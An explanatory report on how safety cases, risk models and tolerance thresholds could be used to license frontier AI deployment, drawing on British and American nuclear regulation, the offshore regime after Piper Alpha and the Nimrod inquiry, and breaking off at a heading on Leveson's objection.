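# Safety cases and risk thresholds in licensing the deployment of advanced AI

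## What safety cases, risk models and deployment licences are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Operators in nuclear power, aviation and several other hazardous industries write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build a plant or put it into service. In some of these industries, a regulator must accept the safety case before operation may begin.

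Researchers, government institutes and AI companies have recently become interested in applying safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One possible use is in licensing. Before releasing a new system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator that the system's risk stays within limits the regulator had already set. Such a scheme would draw on both safety cases and risk modelling, which are easy to confuse.

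### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible damage, and harm is the damage that results. For example, an AI model's ability to find flaws in software is a hazard, and a hospital's loss of its records to an attacker is a harm. A hazard leads to harm only through a series of events, and those events may not all happen.

In safety engineering, "risk" means how probable a harm is, taken together with how severe it would be. Other uses of the word are broader. In finance it can refer to uncertainty about returns, and ISO 31000, a widely used management standard, includes effects that turn out well. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick expressed the engineering meaning as three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario *s* then has a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk of a system is the list of all its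 triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*).

Keeping the list matters because an average loses information. Suppose one machine has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a thousand. Both average 0.1 deaths a year. A regulator might tolerate the first machine and refuse the second, but could not tell them apart from the average alone.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They treat AI risk as a combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of the outcomes. Some of these events also happen without AI. For example, criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed. The risk without the AI system is the baseline, and the risk the system adds is the uplift.

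### The parts of a safety case

Someone is baking a cake for a party where one guest has a peanut allergy. The baker's claim is that this cake is safe for that guest to eat at this party. The argument is that peanut could get into the cake only through the ingredients or the kitchen equipment, and that neither introduced any, so the cake is free of peanut. The evidence is the labels on the packets, and a mixer and bowls that came out of the dishwasher that morning.

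A defeater is a reason or finding that, if true, would undermine a claim in the case. Some defeaters undermine the evidence. For example, the flour may have come from an unlabelled jar, so nobody knows which packet it was originally in. Others undermine the argument even if the evidence is sound. A child might put a peanut biscuit on the same plate as the cake, which is a source of contamination the baker never considered. The baker can deal with the first problem by buying a new bag of flour and the second by keeping the cake on a separate table. If the baker can't answer a defeater, they have to weaken or withdraw the claim.

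Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide the contents of a safety case a little differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top-level claim, for instance that risk lies below a stated level. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. For an AI system, it covers who gets access, by what means and with which safeguards. It also covers how much the system can improve before the developer needs a new safety case. In the paper's sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and must prepare a new safety case once the system has gone beyond that allowance.

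The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. A large set of test results or a checklist of good practices is not a safety case by itself, because the reviewer must still work out why those tests or practices are enough.

### How a risk model differs from a safety case

A risk model describes the causal steps from hazard to harm and estimates how likely each step is and how severe the result would be. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the steps and the logic that connects them, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihoods and amounts of harm. They consider both necessary, because decisions about trade-offs require estimates, and estimates without scenarios give an incomplete account of the risk.

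The same cake will serve, with invented figures. The hazard is a jar of peanut butter in the kitchen. There is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody used it with the mixer that morning. Given that, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the dishwasher left a residue; given a residue, a 1 in 5 chance that enough of it reaches the guest's slice to set off a reaction; and given a reaction, a 1 in 10 chance that the guest needs hospital treatment. Multiplied together:

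1/10 × 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

A second path starts with chocolate that contains peanut not listed on the label (1 in 500). Half of these bars contain enough to cause a reaction, and again one reaction in ten leads to hospital, which gives another 1 in 10,000. The risk estimate is the total of the two paths, about 2 in 10,000, with an honest range around it. A modeller who overlooked the chocolate would have estimated half the risk, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

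Touzet and colleagues give an AI example of the same form. A developer releases a model without sufficient safeguards, and the model can devise highly convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). The result is either minor disruption or a widespread power failure, depending on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method if they do, and whether an undetected attack reaches critical infrastructure.

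A risk modeller starts with a hazard, such as the peanut butter, and traces where it could go. Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the cake is safe and works out what would be enough to support it. According to Touzet and colleagues, a safety case needs the minimum set of evidence for a credible argument, while a risk modeller tries to map the ways harm could occur.

Safety cases differ from risk models in several practical ways. Safety cases often replace a claim that nobody can test with a related one that somebody can. For example, "this model cannot help a criminal break into a bank" might become "this model fails a set of hacking exercises". This lets the argument proceed, but the new claim no longer describes how a bank might be robbed. Touzet and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, also warn of "argumentative closure", in which a logically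 compelling case can hide plausible failures that nobody examined. Whoever writes a safety case has to end up confident that the system is safe enough, whereas a risk model can be useful even when its estimate spans a wide and worrying range.

Safety cases and risk models differ less in practice than in theory. Searching for defeaters in a safety case requires thinking about how things go wrong, and a risk model's scenarios and estimates can serve as evidence for the claim that a developer has identified and estimated the main hazards. Risk models can also leave hazards unexamined. Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can foresee every sequence of events for a technology as general as AI, so modellers must choose which scenarios to pursue, and any path they leave out adds zero to the total risk estimate. They conclude that safety cases should not replace risk models, and that the two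 can complement each other.

### Capability thresholds and tolerance thresholds

"Threshold" has two meanings in AI policy. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. A tolerance threshold is the level of risk above which a regulator will not accept deployment, and it is fixed before an application is made.

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies under which they assess and reduce the risks of their systems. The US government has also provided for one in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order instructs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough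 to count as "covered frontier models", a test that does not involve quantifying harm. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues give an example of a tolerance threshold: the risk is unacceptable if the probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year. The number is purely illustrative. The form matters because the threshold specifies an outcome, an amount of harm, a likelihood and a period of time, and the results of a risk model are expressed in the same terms.

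A score on a capability test cannot be compared directly with a limit of that kind. A model open to anyone with a free account poses a different risk from the same model restricted to 200 vetted laboratories, although its capability is identical. Risk can also change while the model and its users stay the same, if defenders repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, because the scores leave out who the attackers are, what they are targeting and how the harm would come about. A benchmark may also measure the intended capability imperfectly.

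Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because a developer can measure what a model does in the laboratory before release, whereas nobody can observe a yearly risk of one in ten million. But somebody still has to explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough, and Buhl and colleagues make this explanation part of the safety case. The explanation depends on a view of how much risk is tolerable, even if nobody has written that view down.

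Regulators in other industries also impose fixed requirements, which must be met however unlikely the accident they guard against. For example, an airliner must be able to climb away safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even though such failures are rare. Tolerance thresholds and fixed requirements together make up the acceptance criteria that a regulator uses to judge an application.

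### What makes a permission a licence

A deployment licence is a permission that a developer must obtain from a regulator before putting an AI system into use, and that the regulator can refuse, limit or withdraw. Notification is a weaker arrangement, in which a business must tell the authority what it is doing but does not need approval. For example, someone opening a café in England must register it with the local council, which cannot refuse the registration. To sell wine there, the owner needs a licence and must wait for the council to decide whether to grant it.

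Certification is a statement by a body, often private, that a product or organisation meets a given standard. A regulator may require a certificate as one condition of a licence, but the certificate alone does not give permission. Touzet and colleagues use both "deployment certification" and deployment licences for a decision that would be a licence in the sense above.

A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because it isn't legally binding. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the two sides set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news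 site Semafor, describes as nonbinding. A company that missed the deadline would break its promise to the White House but could still release its models.

A licence also differs from a power to block a product, under which developers can release by default and officials need a reason to intervene. Licensing keeps the product off the market until the developer has made its case, so it is well suited to safety cases.

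### The proposal and the position in December 2026

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers of advanced AI build risk models and that independent experts audit them. The outputs could then serve as evidence in the developer's safety case, or go to the licensing regulator, who would compare them with tolerance thresholds set beforehand. They think a country's preference between these options depends on how it wants to share responsibility between regulators and industry. They present the scheme as one possible framework and leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers.

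No regulator appears to license general-purpose AI models on this basis as of early December 2026, though this is most open to dispute in the United States. Executive Order 14409 provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make such vetting compulsory. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them out of public use. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, concludes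 that these steps amount to licensing in practice. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House maintained it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model.

Even if the critics are right about the effect, the arrangement lacks the features that matter here. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026), whose author also wrote the advocacy group's article, reports that in October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, let alone whether officials compare any estimate of risk with any limit.

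In the United States, existing laws in California, New York and Illinois take another approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had worked on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

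The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to model systemic risks, but the AI Act does not require developers to get a permit before releasing a model. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could sway public opinion. This is closer to a licence, though the review focuses on content and data rather than the likelihood of large-scale harm. In Britain, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has argued that a national AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

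A regulator that wanted to start would also face a technical obstacle. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. They wrote the paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The open questions they listed included how to word the topmost claim and how to put a number on the confidence an argument deserves.

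## How nuclear regulators use safety cases and risk estimates

British and American nuclear regulators have judged safety claims for decades. Both publish risk figures and compare operators' estimates with them, but neither grants a licence based on a favourable comparison alone.

### One reactor's path through British licensing

Hinkley Point C, a pair of reactors that the French company EDF is building in Somerset, went through licensing in the usual British order, with one exception. The first step was generic design assessment, in which a company asks the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, to examine a new reactor design before anyone applies to build it. According to ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*, this step is voluntary, and ONR and the Environment Agency developed it at the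 government's request after the 2006 Energy Review.

The assessment of the Hinkley Point design ran from 2007 to December 2012. ONR then issued a design acceptance confirmation, which settles most arguments about the design in advance but does not give anyone permission to build it. In September 2026 the energy department told regulators to start assessing another design, a gas-cooled reactor from X-energy, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

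Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a site licence from ONR. Hinkley Point C received its licence in November 2012, a few weeks before the design assessment ended. ONR could grant it early because the licence did not by itself allow the company to build the reactors. The licence imposed a set of conditions on the company, and ONR has used them to control the project. The standard set has 36 conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

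Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing safety cases at every phase of the plant's life. Under condition 23(1), the licensee must write an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must identify the limits within which that operation is safe. For example, if the safety case depends on two emergency pumps, the operating rules must specify what staff do when only one is working. Other conditions apply at particular times, such as condition 19, which ONR's guidance on condition 14 says requires documents justifying the safety of a new installation.

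The safety case develops in stages, starting with a pre-construction safety report, followed by reports before commissioning and before operation, and finally a station safety report for the working plant. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the guidance its inspectors use, says that an early safety case is mostly a statement of intentions, claims and principles, while a case for an operating plant needs developed arguments and evidence. For instance, an early report can claim that a pump will start reliably, but a later one needs results from testing the installed pump.

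Hold points separate these stages, and the licensee cannot pass one without ONR's consent. ONR gave its consent for Hinkley Point C's first safety-related concrete in 2017, more than four years after granting the licence. An operating reactor also needs consent to restart after each periodic maintenance shutdown. Consent is one of several powers in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Another is approval. Once ONR has approved a procedure, the licensee cannot change it without permission.

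Condition 15 requires periodic safety reviews, which British operators normally carry out every ten years. Reviewers look at how the plant has aged, what has gone wrong there and elsewhere, and whether the original design assumptions still hold. Climate change, for instance, may have raised the potential flood level above what the designers planned for. The licensee must also update the safety case between reviews when the plant, its surroundings or the relevant science changes.

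The licensee owns the safety case throughout. Inspectors examine a sample of it, chosen according to the risks, and do not write or repair it. ONR's draft also covers safety cases written with the help of AI. The licensee should check that the material is fit for its purpose and tell readers where AI had a substantial influence.

### Two levels, and a duty that applies at both

ONR's risk figures come from the tolerability of risk framework that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, published in 1988. HSE set the boundary of unacceptable risk at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. It considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

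ONR has turned this scheme into pairs of figures for different exposures and accidents. It calls the upper figure a basic safety level. The lower one has been a basic safety objective, which the 2026 draft renames a "regulatory focus level". These are some of the pairs:

| What ONR compares | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that accidents at the site kill a given person | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
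| Frequency of accidents that give someone off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Frequency of accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Dose to a person off the site in normal operation | 1 millisievert a year | 0.02 millisieverts a year (0.1 in the 2026 draft) |

The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. People in Britain receive about 2.7 a year on average, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

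The upper level is less strict than a limit. ONR's predecessor called it a "basic safety limit" until the 2006 edition of the principles, according to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*. Some of the dose figures, such as 1 millisievert for the public, are also legal limits, but the rest of the framework has no legal status. ONR expects a new plant to meet the upper level. An old plant that exceeds it may keep running only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk. If there is no plan, ONR considers shutting down the plant.

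ALARP is the legal duty at every level of risk. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition that the draft would replace, makes clear that it applies even below the broadly acceptable level. Operators start by meeting established good practice in engineering and management. They then ask what else they could do, and must do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

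*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce commissioned by the British government, describes how the industry applies that test. At the upper level, an operator may reject a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. At the lower level, an operator may reject it if it costs more than its benefit. For example, if a new filter would prevent £100,000 worth of harm over the life of a plant, an operator would have to install it at any price up to £1 million at the upper level, or up to £100,000 at the lower level.

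### From a power cut to a risk estimate

The accident estimates that ONR compares with these levels come from probabilistic safety analysis, which has three levels of its own. Level 1 estimates how often an accident would damage the reactor core. Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material would then escape, how much would escape and how soon. Level 3 estimates the resulting doses and deaths, accounting for wind, weather and evacuation.

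Analysts build much of Level 1 from event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. In a small example with invented figures, a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once in ten years. Its two backup diesel generators both fail 1 in 500 of those times. A steam-driven pump can then cool the core for a few hours, until its control batteries run down, but it fails 1 time in 10. If it works, there is still a 1 in 6 chance that power returns too late.

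| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0998 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 0.00015 |
| Both fail | Works | No | Core damage | 0.00003 |
| Both fail | Fails | Too late to matter | Core damage | 0.00002 |

For example, the frequency in the third row is 1/10 × 1/500 × 9/10 × 1/6. The four frequencies add up to 0.1, the frequency of losing the grid, so the tree covers every case. The two core-damage rows add up to 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000 a year, which is the Level 1 result.

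For Level 2, suppose the containment building fails early in 1 of 25 core-damage accidents, so the frequency of a large early release is 2 in a million a year. For Level 3, suppose a particular neighbour of the plant would die in 1 of 20 such releases. That person's risk of death is then 1 in 10 million a year, below ONR's lower level. But if the same release would eventually kill more than 100 people, its frequency of 2 in a million a year falls between the two levels for large accidents. An inspector who looked only at the individual risk would stop asking for improvements too early.

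The 1 in 500 chance that both diesel generators fail may be the weakest figure in the tree. If each generator fails 1 time in 50 and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 2,500, and the estimate of core damage falls to 1 in 100,000. But contaminated fuel or a flood could disable both at once, as the 2011 tsunami disabled most of the generators at Fukushima. An analyst who assumed independence would have understated the risk fivefold. Operators test their generators regularly and record the failures, but few comparable records exist for the steps in an AI accident, such as whether attackers adapt a model to a new use.

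### The American report and the American goals

In the United States, a reactor developer submits a safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the developer submits a preliminary version with its application for a construction permit and a final version with its application for an operating licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 52 combines the two steps into one. The report describes the site, the plant and its operating limits, and uses deterministic analysis to show that the design can withstand a set of postulated accidents.

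An American safety analysis report serves many of the same purposes as a British safety case, but under different law. British health and safety law mostly sets goals and lets the operator choose how to meet them. ONR's guide to ALARP distinguishes these goal-based duties from prescriptive ones, which may set a numerical limit or specify the means of compliance. American applicants have had to satisfy many more prescriptive rules. The NRC also has no equivalent of the ten-yearly review. It inspects plants continually, requires operators to keep their reports up to date, and issues renewable licences for up to 40 years.

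The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident. Unlike HSE, it defined tolerable risk relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the surrounding population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC has taken the ordinary risk of accidental death to be about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year, half of HSE's broadly acceptable figure.

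Checking a plant directly against those goals would require a Level 3 analysis, so NRC staff normally use figures from earlier in the chain. Core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000. The reactor in the event tree is at half the first figure and a fifth of the second, but the tree covers only the loss of grid power. If two other starting events, such as a fire and a burst pipe, each added the same frequency of core damage, the total would be 15 in 100,000 a year, above the staff's figure of 10 in 100,000.

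### Why a good number does not win a licence

Suppose the designers of that reactor remove one diesel generator and make the steam-driven pump reliable enough to keep the estimated risk of core damage the same. ONR's inspectors would still object if safety now depended too heavily on the pump. Both the 2014 principles and the draft require defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that an unexpected failure of one does not cause an accident. The risk estimate would be too low if the designers had overestimated the pump's reliability.

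ONR's draft places other limits on the use of numbers. An operator cannot justify a period of higher risk solely by its short duration, or by averaging the risk over a longer time to make it look small. For accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactive material, the operator should show either that the sequence is physically impossible or that the design makes it extremely unlikely. Showing that it is extremely unlikely calls for both probabilistic and deterministic methods. Where a hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself.

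American practice is similar. The safety goals did not replace the NRC's regulations, and the legal test for a licence is adequate protection of public health and safety. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's guidance on changes to existing plants, an operator can use a risk analysis to argue for a change that would raise the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million a year, a very small increase. The change must still comply with the regulations (unless the operator seeks an exemption), preserve defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins. The operator must also monitor its effects.

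Risk estimates affect decisions in both countries by showing which weaknesses matter most, and British operators also use them to decide whether an improvement is worth its cost. ONR doesn't always expect a detailed calculation, but its inspectors need enough information to judge how the plant compares with the two levels.

### Britain's dispute over caution and cost

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce to review nuclear regulation, and the economist John Fingleton later led it. Its report that November found Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Fingleton blamed regulators, government and industry, and made 47 recommendations.

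One of his main complaints is that regulators and operators came to treat the lower level as a target, when ONR intended it to mark the point at which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements. Designers similarly treated regulators' examples of good practice as rules. Operators often found it easier to add another safety feature than to argue that they didn't need one.

The report gives two examples from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. In the first, some inspectors objected to the height of the reactor's spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a plant of a different type. One alternative was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. In the second, designers added costly air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

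These examples are hard to check because Fingleton left out direct references to the supporting evidence, partly so that contributors could speak openly. He also acknowledges that regulation is not the only reason why projects run late. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the government's reforms are based on assumption and downplay safety risks. They suggest that the cost of maintaining Britain's submarine industry is a less visible motive for the reforms.

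Fingleton's criticism of the 0.02 millisievert figure is easier to assess, because he shows where it came from. ONR started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. It then applied the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose carries some risk and that the risk of death rises by 5 per cent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts):

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

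A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much. Fingleton considers the result far too cautious, partly because the model is uncertain at such low doses.

He recommended that the government define tolerable risk itself and direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. He also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a broader test of proportionality. Courts have applied the existing test inconsistently, and Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute.

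The UK government had already accepted all 47 recommendations in principle when it published its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* in March 2026. It undertook to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time, and promised to define gross disproportion in legislation. It gave the question of tolerable risk to an expert panel due to report in June, and left the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework outside the panel's remit. The government thought safety cases had become too detailed and served mainly to satisfy regulators. It wanted short, practical documents that operators understand and use.

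In June, ONR replaced two guides to safety cases with a single simpler one (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). In July it published the draft principles, along with a consultation document explaining why it was renaming the lower level (ONR, 2026). The new name is meant to show inspectors where to direct their attention, and they should not seek further improvements once a plant meets that level. ONR kept the main accident figures but raised several dose figures, including the one for people living near a plant, which went from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year.

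On the linear model, 0.1 millisieverts carries a risk of 5 in a million a year, which is above the risk level from which ONR derived the old figure. ONR justified the new figure by the doses it expects around nuclear sites and how accurately people can measure them, not by a new estimate of how harmful radiation is. Its predecessor lowered several of these figures in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although risk estimates had barely changed.

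The reforms are behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. ONR plans to publish its final principles by the end of 2026, but to update the risk figures only after it has the panel's findings. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that in November the government was still aiming to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 and wanted design assessments to take two years.

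### New American rules

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also ordered it to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Britain is keeping the model.

American law requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it permits the construction of a reactor, even if nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule in effect since 15 May 2026, loosened the hearing procedure in response to the order and to a 2024 act of Congress.

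A larger change, the new licensing route called Part 53, began before the order. Congress called for it in a 2019 law, with a deadline of the end of 2027. The NRC finished more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and lists 29 April 2026 as the rule's effective date. The older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain available and suit large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 is open to any reactor technology, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the older routes.

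Part 53 brings American licensing closer to the British approach, while British ministers are trying to stop that approach from becoming a set of fixed rules. An AI regulator could have the same problem. If it published a risk level below which it would not scrutinize a system further, developers might well design to that level, whatever the regulator called it.

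## What other industries show about whether safety cases work

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them. Offshore oil and gas provides better evidence because Britain began requiring safety cases there on a known date, and platforms leak often enough for leak counts to be useful data. The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a military aircraft, and the closest precedent for licensing an AI system comes from automated vehicles.

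### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

On 6 July 1988, the night crew of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, restarted a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate escaped through the loosely covered opening and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into connected pipelines. This fed the fire, and 167 people died.

At the time, the Department of Energy regulated offshore safety through detailed rules. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp) says these rules encouraged companies to aim for compliance and gave them little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators study those dangers themselves and present their findings in a safety case. He also wanted a different regulator, and the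 government gave the job to HSE.

Regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every installation in British waters. The operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. After November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE staff added up the expected deaths in 13 safety cases that contained enough figures, before and after the improvements that operators had planned. The expected total fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 per cent, and three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. These were forecasts from documents that companies had written to gain HSE's acceptance.

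The evidence that the reviews led to changes is firmer. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that an operator had to resolve before HSE would accept its safety case, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. In response, operators fitted new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes, among other things. Most workers who answered a survey said the requirement made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks, although almost a quarter wrongly thought safety cases were instructions from HSE.

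The regulations' own effect on platform safety is much harder to judge. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the evaluation, and nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Some companies had also made improvements before 1992 because they knew the regulations were coming. By the end of 1995, complying had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion.

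The record of oil and gas leaks is longer. Acheampong and colleagues analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for the type, age and location of installations and the depth of water. They found that the rate fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the period. They credit both the companies and the regulator for the decline.

Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The trend is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price. When they estimate each year separately, the rate stays within about 10 per cent of its 1995 level until 2005, and only then falls to about 40 per cent below it. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 rate, probably because of a fault in the data or the model. The data also begin after the regulations took effect, so they cannot show whether leaks were more common before. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases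 2001-2008* reported a recent rise in the more serious leaks, while HSE was aiming to cut them by 10 per cent a year.

Evidence from other industries that safety cases work is weak. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the overall evidence for their value as poor, even though they work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will pay to develop the same system twice, with and without a safety case, so that researchers can compare the results. Most other safety activities have the same problem. Habli and colleagues therefore think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

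### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Most likely, fuel overflowed and reached a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The duct dated from about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had added to the danger.

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished in 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that if the people responsible for the safety case had prepared it with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

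BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. Haddon-Cave's report found that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hot duct was in both groups. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

The defence ministry's Nimrod team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It then assessed the unresolved hazards itself and rated the duct "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

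The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft every day took no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

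He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were so long and obscure that few people could use them, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Authors often described an old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, and advised the ministry to keep them but make them shorter.

The Nimrod's history gives little support to the methods that came before safety cases, because those methods left the design flaws in place for more than 30 years. It is also a poor test of licensing, because no outside regulator could refuse permission to fly. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and accepted it.

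But an outside regulator does not solve the problem by itself. British railways had one in 1999, when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

### Leveson's objection

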